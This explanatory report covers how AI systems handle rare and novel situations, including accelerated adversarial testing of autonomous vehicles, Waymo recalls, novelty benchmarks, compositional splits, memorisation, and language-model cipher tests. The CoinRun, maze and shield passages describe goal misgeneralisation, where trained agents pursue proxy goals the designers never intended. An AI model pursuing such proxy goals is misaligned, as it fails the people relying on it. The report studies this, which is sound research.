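Importance sampling is harder to apply to driving than to a wet floor because a journey involves thousands of decisions by other drivers. Changing the probabilities of all those decisions would make the weights vary so much that the estimate would be useless. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing only a few decisions. Its simulated traffic follows probabilities from recorded driving nearly all the time, but at dangerous moments one car may do something hostile.

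The simulator ranks each possible manoeuvre by its *criticality*:

$$\text{criticality} = P(\text{manoeuvre}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{manoeuvre})$$

Suppose a nearby car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in and a 1 in 100 chance of braking hard. A cut-in would cause a crash one time in 10, and hard braking one time in 1,000. Multiplying the two chances for each maneuver makes the cut-in ten times as critical as the braking. The simulator might follow ordinary traffic half the time and choose maneuvers in proportion to their criticality the other half. This raises the chance of a cut-in from 0.1 percent to about 45 percent, so a crash that follows a cut-in has to count as about 0.0022 of a crash.

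The simulator estimates the chance of a crash using simplified models of the car under test, since testers usually don't know exactly how it will react. Errors in these models make the test less efficient, but mixing in ordinary traffic limits the loss of efficiency. In the experiments, the simulator changed fewer than 2 percent of nearby cars' manoeuvres. For one driving policy, it needed 87,400 drives of 400 metres, compared with 43.9 million in ordinary simulated traffic. For another, it needed about 6,000 times fewer drives. The weighted rates of different types of accident matched those in ordinary simulated traffic.

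A later paper, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), trained a network to decide when other cars should attack. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because nearly all the training data came from uneventful driving. The new method discarded every step in which a crash was unlikely, which removed 99.3 percent of the steps in one experiment. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why this helps. If the uneventful steps contribute nothing to the gradient on average, they only add noise. When one step in a million is useful, discarding the rest can make the gradient's variance about a million times smaller.

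When the trained network controlled the traffic, a crash occurred in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6 million in ordinary simulated traffic. Testing with the network therefore took about 2,100 times fewer drives to reach the required precision. The reduction was similar for a second driving policy that the network had not trained against. The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it.

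The weights correct the results to match simulated traffic, which may differ from traffic on real roads. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of two cars at a roundabout. If the simulation leaves a little more space between them than real drivers do, it will underestimate the crash rate. The 2021 simulator also used only recordings of motorway driving in daylight on dry roads. A flooded road was outside the support of its traffic model, so accelerated testing could not have produced one.

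Other methods search for crashes without estimating how often they occur. Engineers can learn a lot from the failures found, but a long list could mean either that the car is unsafe or that the search is effective. Searches can also produce unrealistic traffic. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an opposing driver with a reward that favours collisions caused by plausible behaviour, while *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalises attacks that depart too far from normal traffic.

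### Rare events on real roads

Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so a situation that arises once in a million trips comes up about every two weeks. The company's recent recalls give an idea of which situations still cause trouble.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, and the company recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software detected the hazard and the car slowed down, but it then continued into the water. A test of whether the car could detect floods would have missed this failure. Waymo's immediate response was to update its maps and restrict driving in severe weather, which reduces how often the cars encounter floods but doesn't improve how they handle them.

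During a large power cut in San Francisco the previous December, robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock. This shows a weakness in counting miles. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a power cut affects many cars at once. Cars can drive millions of miles and encounter many broken traffic lights without ever driving on a night when the lights fail across a city.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for a similar problem, in which cars drove past signs closing a ramp. Neither report describes the training data, so outsiders cannot tell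 whether these situations were novel to the software or merely rare.

It is also difficult to tell whether a repair has worked. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the American road safety regulator began investigating whether the update had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the update. That is clear evidence that the problem persisted, but not that its rate stayed the same. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many times the cars met a stopped school bus before and after the update.

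### Novelty has no natural rate

An engineer can measure how often wet floors occur and use that frequency as a weight, but can't do the same for a jukebox, which never appears in the training distribution. There is also no list of everything else that might appear for the first time. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the space of possible novelties as unbounded and adds that a novelty may not matter for the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can ignore the height of a lamp, even if height is a new concept for it.

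The result of a novelty test therefore depends on which novelties its designers chose. Suppose a robot can handle every new colour but no new rule about how doors work. It will score 90 percent on a test with nine new colours and one new rule, and 10 percent on a test with one new colour and nine new rules. Both scores are correct, but neither predicts how often the robot will fail in an unfamiliar house. More trials would make each score more precise but would not remove the difference between them.

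A tester can get a meaningful success rate by first defining a larger collection to sample from. If a catalogue lists 1,000 household objects and the tester picks 100 at random to keep out of training, success on those 100 is a good estimate of success on the rest of the catalogue, but not on objects outside it. The same applies to held-out goals and held-out environments, such as new rooms from the program that generated the training rooms.

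Researchers often report the *generalisation gap*, which is performance on the training tasks minus performance on the held-out ones. For the ordinary robot policy that Jung and colleagues tested with exact positions, the gap was around 50 percentage points. But a small gap does not mean that an agent performs well. One of Wang and colleagues' grasping policies had a negative gap because it had barely learned the task.

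Held-out tests also have to stay separate from both training and the design of the method. An agent that relabels its failures may practise a test goal by accident, and researchers who adjust their methods after every test gradually fit those methods to it. ARC-AGI-3 keeps some of its games private for this reason. If a robot learns during the test, the jukebox is new to it only in the first trial, and further trials mostly measure how fast it learns about the jukebox. An engineer can run a million trials with a wet floor without this problem.

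### Measuring recovery from a change

*NovGrid* lets an agent continue learning after its grid world changes, and that learning is worth measuring in its own right. *NovGrid* includes eleven types of change, grouped by whether they affect objects or actions and by how they affect the length of the best solution. A *barrier* makes the best solution longer, for example when a door begins to need two keys. A *shortcut* makes it shorter, for example when the door no longer needs a key. A *delta* leaves the length unchanged, for example when a different key opens the door.

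Three measurements describe how the agent responds:

- **The drop at the change.** *NovGrid* compares the trained agent with one that acts at random, before the trained agent has had any chance to adapt. An agent that does no better than random has lost everything useful.
- **The time to recover.** This is the number of steps before performance becomes stable again.
- **Final performance.** An agent may recover quickly but settle for a poor solution.

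In a demonstration, an agent trained for 500,000 steps to open a door with one of two keys, and then the other key became the right one. The agent used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with no special means of adapting. Immediately after the change, it scored 0.05, compared with zero for a random agent. After one more episode of learning, it scored 0.22. It needed about 300,000 steps to become stable and ended at about 0.8, below its level before the change.

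A shortcut may cause no drop in score. If a locked door is now unlocked, an agent that still fetches the key will earn as much as before and appear perfectly robust. Only a comparison with the best possible score in the new world reveals that it missed the shortcut. A test that measures only the drop would therefore rate an agent very highly even if it never noticed shortcuts.

*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compares PPO with two agents that learn a model of the world and practise inside it. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its model. WorldCloner learns explicit rules, such as which key opens a door, and revises a rule when an observation contradicts it. Balloch ran each test three times.

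| Type of change | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | A different key opens the door | DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Barrier | Harmless lava becomes deadly | DreamerV2 and WorldCloner adapted equally fast; PPO did not reach the maximum |
| Shortcut | Deadly lava becomes harmless | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO; DreamerV2 never found the shortcut |

DreamerV2 did best on one change and worst on another, so an average over all three would depend on how many changes of each type the tester included. It may have failed on the latter because it practises in a model that still predicts that lava is deadly. As long as it avoids lava, it will not observe anything that corrects the model.

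Recovery times can mislead if some runs never recover. In his comparison of exploration methods, Balloch calculated them only from runs that mastered both the old and the new task. By that measure, a method that recovers quickly in two runs out of ten and fails in the other eight can score better than one that recovers slowly every time. An evaluation therefore needs both the average recovery time and the share of runs that recover, and Balloch reports both.

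### Changing one difficulty at a time

A held-out task can be difficult because it is new or because it includes something the agent has seldom practised. To separate these explanations, a tester can keep each part equally common in training and testing and change only how the parts combine. Suppose the robot knows four verbs and four objects, which make sixteen instructions. The tester holds out four instructions that together use each verb and each object once, and trains the robot equally on the other twelve. Each verb and each object then appears in a quarter of the instructions in both training and testing. If the robot fails on the held-out instructions, the rarity of a word cannot be the reason.

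Daniel Keysers and colleagues at Google automated this idea in 2020 for questions about films that a network had to translate into database queries. They called the basic parts atoms and the combinations compounds. Their program chose training and test questions with nearly the same frequencies of atoms but very different compounds. It measured the difference as

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\,\alpha}\, q_k^{\,1-\alpha}$$

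where $p_k$ is the frequency of part or combination $k$ in training and $q_k$ its frequency in the test. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if nothing in the test occurs in training.

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how much rarity counts. For atoms it was 0.5, so their frequencies had to match closely. For compounds it was 0.1, which makes absence from training matter much more than low frequency. If a compound is a hundred times rarer in training than in the test, its term in the sum is 37 percent smaller than it would be if the frequencies matched, whereas the term for an absent compound is zero. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the rare compound's term would shrink by 90 percent, and the measure would hardly distinguish it from an absent one.

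Keysers and colleagues tested three types of network, which answered over 95 percent of questions correctly when the training and test questions were split at random, and under 20 percent when the split made their compounds differ as much as possible. In 2022, Andrew Drozdov and colleagues reached about 95 percent on the difficult splits by prompting a large language model to break each question into simpler parts. But the web text used to train a large language model may include some of the held-out combinations, so splitting the smaller question dataset no longer guarantees that they are new to the model.

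Voigt and colleagues also separated the two difficulties. They ran one test of their program-writing networks on changed proportions and another on programs from outside the training region.

A tester who wants to vary only rarity can train several copies of the household robot and give each a different number of snuffer episodes, such as 5, 25 and 125, in runs of the same total length. The tester should repeat this with other objects in the rare position, in case snuffers are simply hard to grip. Combining this with held-out instructions gives four measurements. Suppose the robot succeeds 90 percent of the time with a common object and a practised instruction. Success falls to 60 percent if only the object is rare and to 72 percent if only the instruction is new. If each difficulty reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, a rare object in a new instruction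 should give

$$90\% \times \frac{60}{90} \times \frac{72}{90} = 48\%$$

A result well below 48 percent would mean that the two difficulties make each other worse. The published Playroom results do not include all four measurements.

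## Why skill at one does not bring skill at the other

Training that prepares an agent for new situations may not help it with rare ones, and vice versa. A new situation usually requires a general rule, such as "go to the coin, wherever it is", while a rare one often requires a particular fact, such as what a candle snuffer looks like. An agent has to learn both in the same training run, but it may learn little about particular facts from data that teach general rules.

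### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The layouts varied widely, but the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

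The coin was the only source of reward, but going to the coin and going right earned the same amount in every training level. The coin could never appear in the middle of a training level.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some training levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

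Two percent of 100,000 levels is 2,000, so these agents met a misplaced coin about 80 times as often as the household robot meets a snuffer. But frequency alone probably doesn't explain the result. If an agent that always runs to the end hits half of the misplaced coins by accident, it already earns 99 percent of the possible reward and has little to gain by changing. The household agent that fails on its ten rarest objects is in a similar position, with 99.7 percent of its possible reward.

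A likely difference is that all 2,000 unusual levels teach the same rule, to go to the coin, and that rule also works in the other 98,000. What the robot learns about snuffers helps only with snuffers, and later updates about cups may undo it. A few exceptions can therefore be enough for an agent to learn a general rule, but not a long list of separate facts.

Each agent's policy and value function had learned different shortcuts from the original levels. The value function had learned to favour the end wall. It gave its highest estimates when the character was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The policy had learned to go right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the policy sent the character straight through it all 114 times that the character got there.

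### How much variation is enough?

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different algorithm and network. An agent trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, so it collected coins placed elsewhere only by accident. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which suggests a weak tendency to go for it.

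Langosco and colleagues rarely moved the coin, but when they did, they could put it in any accessible place in the level. Shah and colleagues moved it often and spread the coins evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level, so at least two thirds of them lay short of the end. The resulting agent collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where a coin could never appear during training.

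Limited variation worked less well in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and when they moved it, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using regions of different sizes. Larger regions improved the results in fully randomised mazes, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

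One plausible reason is that heading for the corner still brought the mouse close to the cheese, while a character that runs to the end wall can miss a coin completely. If so, the amount of variation matters less than how often that variation makes the shortcut fail. The experiments also used different games and algorithms, so this comparison can't settle the question.

A grid game from Shah and colleagues shows that an agent can also see too few exceptions. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point whenever a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were useful. In 200-step tests, these agents destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

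The agents' training rewarded apples and never shields, so it contained the information they needed. But situations without monsters were too rare for them to learn when to stop collecting shields. Other agents, trained on episodes of 100 steps, spent more time without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200.

Training also has to vary the right feature. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they placed at random so that the agent could not rely on location. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. The agent could not have learned from the varied positions whether colour or shape mattered, because the two always occurred together. It followed colour here, although shape usually mattered more in Brown and Young's mazes.

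An agent can fail this way even when all the objects are familiar. In a game with keys and chests, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

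### Learning from context or from memory

An agent can sometimes handle a new object because its current input identifies the object. If a card beside the jukebox is labeled "jukebox", a robot that can use the card does not need to have seen a jukebox before. This is *in-context learning*, in which a network uses examples in its current input without changing its parameters. *In-weights learning* stores knowledge in the parameters during training. The robot needs in-weights learning for the snuffer because the snuffer will appear again without a card.

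In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues studied what kind of data leads a transformer to learn in each way. Several of them, including Stephanie Chan, had also built Zipf's Playroom. The experiment used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, with 20 drawings of each.

Each training sequence contained eight drawings with their labels, followed by a ninth drawing for the model to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could either copy the label from the matching drawings or recall it from earlier sequences. A second character also appeared three times, so choosing the most frequent label was not enough. The remaining sequences contained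 nine randomly chosen characters, so the model usually had to recall the label.

After training, two tests separated the two kinds of learning.

| Test | The eight labelled drawings | The drawing to label | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Four each of two characters that never appeared in training, labelled 0 and 1 at random | One of the same two characters | 1 in 2 |
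| In-weights learning | Eight different characters from training, with their usual labels | A ninth character from training | Usually 1 in 1,600 |

The model can't rely on memory in the first test, because it has never seen the characters and their labels are arbitrary. It has to rely on memory in the second test, because the character it must label isn't in the context.

When all characters were equally common, improving one ability weakened the other. A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and mirroring the drawings, had the same effect.

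When there are more characters, each appears less often, which makes memorising harder. But even after the same number of appearances per character, the model with 1,600 characters had memorised much less than models with fewer. Memorising is less useful to a model that can copy most of its answers from the context.

The researchers then used a Zipfian distribution to make some of the 12,800 characters more common than others. With an exponent of 1, the most common character accounts for 10 percent of draws, the ten most common together for 29 percent, and the rarest for about one in 128,000. Models trained on this distribution could both label new characters from context and remember the ten most common characters in training.

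On the other 12,790 characters, however, in-weights learning stayed at chance for every exponent tested. At an exponent of 1, a model could therefore label a character it had never seen if the context included labelled examples, but could not label a rare character from training if the context did not. The chance-level result is an average over all 12,790 characters, so the model may still have learned a few of them, such as the eleventh most common.

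Even at this exponent, the models had both abilities but did not reliably use the right one. The researchers calculated the in-context scores above by comparing only the model's scores for the labels 0 and 1. When they let it choose from all possible labels, these models were less likely than other models to pick one from the context, and their accuracy was lower. In-context learning declined with steeper distributions. At an exponent of 3, the three most common characters made up 97 percent of the data, so the models had little else to learn from.

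In-context learning also depended on the type of network. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, never did better than chance at it when trained on the same data.

### When memory takes over

A theory from 2024 explains this competition by comparing how accurate memory and context are for each input. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, consider a model with two predictors. One remembers the label of each input, and the other copies labels from the context, giving more weight to similar examples. For each input, the model learns to use whichever predictor has the lower expected error. (The lead author is Bryan Chan, not Stephanie Chan.)

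The memory predictor improves as it sees the same input more often. After $N$ appearances, its error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most about

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

where $C$ is the number of labels and the error is in nats. The context predictor has a different limit. It always gives some weight to irrelevant examples, so its error cannot fall below a certain level, however long training continues.

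Suppose there are ten labels and only three of the eight examples in the context are relevant. With the settings used to illustrate the theory, the context predictor's error is at least 0.19 nats. If the labels contain no noise, the bound on the memory predictor's error falls to that level after an input has appeared about 110 times, ignoring some smaller terms. Memory is then the better choice for that input. An input that makes up 1 percent of the data appears 110 times in about 11,000 samples, while one that makes up 0.001 percent needs about 11 million.

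The theory therefore predicts that context will remain useful longer for rare inputs than for common ones. Bryan Chan and colleagues tested this on artificial data with five common classes, which made up 90 percent of examples, and five rare ones. To see which predictor a transformer was using, they showed it familiar inputs whose labels in the context differed from those in training.

As the training set grew from 64 examples to about a million, the transformer first stopped following the new labels for common classes, and later for rare ones. In between, it used memory for the common classes and context for the rare ones. With enough added noise to make memorising difficult, the transformer kept learning in context throughout.

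Experiments on Omniglot, with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones, gave a similar result. The transformer could at first label rare characters from context, but it lost this ability with larger training sets. In these experiments, collecting more data, the usual remedy for rarity, weakened a skill the model would need to handle something new.

In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) analysed how this competition unfolds during training. They trained transformers to predict the next token (a word or similar unit) in a sequence. The same token usually followed each common token, so a model could memorise the pair. For a rare token, the model had to find an earlier occurrence in the sequence and copy whatever came next.

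Memorising the usual partners takes only one adjustment to the network. Copying from context takes three that have to work together: looking at the previous token, finding an earlier match for the current one, and reading out what followed it. The network therefore learns to memorise first. Once it has done so, it gets the common cases right and they no longer push it to learn copying. The gradient for copying shrinks to the fraction

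$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

where $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ is how often a common token has an unusual partner. If 10 percent of tokens are rare and common tokens always have their usual partner, the gradient is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. If common tokens have an unusual partner a fifth of the time, it is 28 percent. Burstiness has the opposite effect. When the relevant pair appears three times in a long context, the gradient is about three times as large.

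Here the model memorises first, whereas with the artificial classes and Omniglot it relied on context until memory replaced it. The difference probably comes from how each team defined rarity. Musat and colleagues assume that no rare token occurs twice during training, so memory can never replace copying for them. In Bryan Chan and colleagues' data, rare classes recur, and with enough examples the model can memorise them too.

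The result on gradients also applies to a simplified network, which has attention layers but lacks some other parts of a normal transformer. The proof assumes a very large vocabulary and a well-established memory. However, when Musat and colleagues trained two-layer networks, they also found that the networks memorised first and copied later.

### Why the tail requires memorising

In 2019, the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued that a model must memorise some individual examples to reach the highest possible accuracy on long-tailed data. Memorising is still often a sign that a model has failed to learn a general rule.

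Suppose a training set of $n$ examples contains exactly one photograph of a snuffer. The photograph might be an oddity, or even have the wrong label, in which case nothing similar is likely to appear again and memorising its label does almost no harm. But it might belong to a small group that makes up about one in $n$ examples, and then memorising its label will help whenever the group appears again. One photograph is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a classifier does better on average by memorising the label.

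The cost of not memorising depends on how often such groups recur:

$$\text{extra error} \approx m_1 \tau_1$$

Here $m_1$ is the number of groups that the classifier saw once and failed to memorise, and $\tau_1$ is their average frequency.

After 1,000 household episodes, about eleven objects have been seen only once. These account for about 1 percent of future episodes, and objects not yet seen account for another 1.1 percent. A classifier that recognises only the objects seen at least twice would therefore make almost twice as many errors as one that also memorises the objects seen once.

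The argument depends on the shape of the tail, because ignoring single examples would barely reduce accuracy if every object were either common or so rare that it would practically never recur. The argument also applies only to labels that the classifier cannot work out from other examples. The classifier cannot learn from cups and spoons that another object is called a snuffer, but experience with spoons may well help the robot pick the snuffer up.

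Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the idea on image collections in 2020. They compared networks trained with and without particular photographs, and identified the photographs that networks tended to label correctly only after training on them. Removing these photographs from training reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random.

The argument also implies that limiting a model's ability to memorise will reduce its accuracy most on rare groups. Some privacy methods deliberately limit memorisation by restricting how much any one person's data can affect the model.

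### Mastering levels without learning the game

An agent can also memorise its training levels instead of learning a general skill. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, created CoinRun to measure how often this happens. Each agent practised on a fixed set of levels and was then tested on others from the same generator. The coin was at the right-hand end in both sets, so although the agent had not seen the test levels before, they were the same kind of level it had practised on.

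All agents had the same amount of practice, regardless of the number of training levels. The table shows the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small network and by agents with a larger one, IMPALA-CNN, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
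| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels played each one roughly 20,000 times. They solved almost all of those levels but only two thirds of the unseen ones. Even after training on 4,000 levels, agents with a small network did 12 percentage points worse on unseen levels. In a separate maze game, agents solved 99 percent of their 16,000 training mazes but 87 percent of unseen ones. The gap disappeared with 128,000 training mazes.

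These results are compatible with Feldman's argument because memorising is useful only if the same thing appears again. The household robot will see its snuffer again, but the CoinRun tests used only levels the agent had never played, so a memorised route through an old level did not help.

The robot has the harder task of memorising some details and ignoring others. It should remember what a snuffer looks like but not where the furniture was when it first lifted one. If it has lifted a snuffer only once, it cannot tell from the reward which details mattered. Many episodes in different rooms would show this, but the robot has few episodes with a rare object.

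Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard methods for discouraging memorisation, with training sets of 500 levels. These included hiding parts of the image, penalising large parameters and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. All improved performance on unseen levels. Making the agents' actions more random helped even more, probably because an agent cannot rely on a fixed sequence of moves when some moves change at random.

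Feldman's argument implies that methods like these could reduce accuracy on rare objects. The CoinRun experiments cannot show whether they do, because every training level was equally likely and none appeared in the test.

### Do larger networks and more varied data remove the conflict?

Part of the conflict comes from the network being too small. With 4,000 training levels, switching to the larger network raised success on unseen levels from 78 to 96 percent and on training levels from 90 to 98 percent. An even larger network did better still, although Cobbe and colleagues found diminishing returns from further increases in size.

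More varied data also helped in several experiments. Training on more levels closed the gap between training and test performance in CoinRun, and agents learned to go to the coin when training included a few misplaced coins. One network developed both kinds of learning when trained on a moderately skewed distribution of characters.

But training on varied levels mainly removes the failures that the variety happens to expose. After training on 16,000 levels, agents with the larger network performed almost as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. Langosco and colleagues used 100,000 levels and a network based on the same design, and their agents still ran past the coin. The agents had learned from the varied layouts how to cross unfamiliar levels, but nothing about where a coin might be.

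Some features stay fixed in any training set, often without anyone noticing. Designers have to anticipate which of these features will change, which Shah and colleagues consider a central difficulty. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which might learn to book restaurant tables rather than to arrange meetings as its user prefers.

Variety helps even less with rare facts, because each new kind of object brings its own facts to learn. Suppose an engineer adds 450 objects to the household's fifty, continuing the same Zipfian distribution. The robot practises with a wider range of shapes, which should help when it meets a jukebox. But in a run of 100,000 episodes, each added object is expected to appear fewer than 25 times, and the last only 0.24 times. The robot would be better prepared for new objects but would also have many more rare ones that it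 had hardly learned. Agents showed the same combination on a small scale in the Playroom's putting task. They applied a general skill to objects they had never practised placing, but succeeded with only about half of the rare ones.

A longer training run would eventually provide enough examples of all 500 objects, but Bryan Chan and colleagues' results suggest that it might also make the robot less likely to use new information about them. If someone put a card reading "today this is called a vase" beside a familiar cup, a robot with a strong memory of cups might ignore the card.

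It is uncertain how far these results apply to much larger models. Stephanie Chan and colleagues point out that large language models have both kinds of learning, and that word frequencies in natural languages roughly follow a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1. The transformers they trained had fewer than a million parameters, so the failure on rare characters does not show that a larger network would fail.

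Bryan Chan and colleagues did find some of the same conflict in Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained it further on eight questions about where particular people live. Before this training, when a prompt said that one of these people lived in an invented city, the model always answered with that city. Afterwards, it sometimes answered with the city it had memorised instead.

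## Rare text and new tasks in large language models

The household robot's designers can count how often a candle snuffer appeared in training, but outsiders usually can't make such counts for a large language model. Such a model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called *pretraining*, and most developers don't publish that text. When a model gets an unusual question wrong, outsiders can't check whether similar questions were rare in the text or missing from it.

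### Estimating what the training text contained

When a model's training text is secret, researchers can count phrases in an open collection of web text and assume that the training text is similar. They can also study models whose developers published the training text. Or they can change a rule in a familiar task, assuming that the altered version is less common.

Some evidence suggests that open collections are a good guide. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the documents relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions in five open collections. The rank correlations between collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that was common in one was usually common in the others. These correlations are weaker evidence about material that open collections leave out, such as text that a company licenses or generates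 itself.

An open collection also can't prove that a phrase is absent from a model's secret training text. If the phrase never occurs in the open collection, and the secret text is similar but ten times as large, then by the rule of three the secret text could still contain about 30 examples. For most language models, calling a phrase "unseen" or a task "novel" is therefore an inference.

### One cipher, likely and unlikely answers

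In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message says, so the message's probability shouldn't matter.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, tested whether the probability of a sentence affects how language models perform. They started with ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less likely set by using a neural network to replace some words, producing sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of those sentences to make the least likely set. They estimated each sentence's probability with GPT-2, an older language model.

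GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the unlikely ones. It showed the same weakness on other tasks with fixed rules.

| Task for GPT-4 | Correct when the answer is likely | Correct when the answer is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

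$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher text}) \propto P(\text{cipher text} \mid \text{answer})\; P(\text{answer})$$

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. A network's estimates are imperfect, so several answers remain possible, and the second factor then gives the most weight to the one that is most common in ordinary text.

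In one test, the correct answer was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed". Suppose the cipher text favoured "chanted" by 20 to 1, while ordinary text made "changed" 100 times as likely in that sentence. Together, they would favour "changed" by 5 to 1. GPT-4 may instead have left one letter undecoded, because rot-13 turns "t" into "g". But across a set of sentences, each with one unlikely word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the likelier sentence more often than the correct one.

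The unlikely sentences are rare in this report's sense because any of them could occur in text. Nearly all of them were probably also new to the model, but so were many of the likely sentences. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a sentence's estimated probability, not of how many times the model encountered it.

### Common and uncommon versions of a task

The frequency of the task matters too. In C4, an open collection of web text, rot-13 (a shift of 13) is over 100 times as common as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts, but less than 3 percent with any other. In one failure with a shift of 10, it answered with Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Bayes' rule may explain this, because a network that can extract almost nothing from the cipher text has only the prior probability of each answer to go on. Claude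 3 handled some rare shifts well, though it too did best at 13.

Another test used Pig Latin, a word game in which "frog" becomes "ogfray". Players disagree about how to change words that begin with a vowel, so "and" can become "andway", "anday", "andyay" or "andhay". The researchers found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these versions, respectively, in the Pile, another open collection. They also tested a fifth version, "andsay", for which they found no examples. The models tended to translate more accurately into versions with more examples, even though all five treat most words identically. The "andsay" version may have been new to the models or just very rare.

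McCoy and colleagues claim only that improbable cases are harder for language models, not impossible. In all these tests, the models had to answer directly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step, its accuracy rose substantially, but it still did better when the answer was likely or the shift was common.

### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI trained its o1 model, released as a preview in September 2024, to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. The worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but o1 was still more accurate when the answer was likely than when it was unlikely.

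For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, it could form acronyms from the second letters of words about as well as from the first letters. But scores near 100 percent can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It was also better at a shift of 13 than one of 12 when the messages were less likely.

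The model was almost equally accurate on first-letter acronyms (100 percent) and second-letter ones (99.9 percent), but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter ones.

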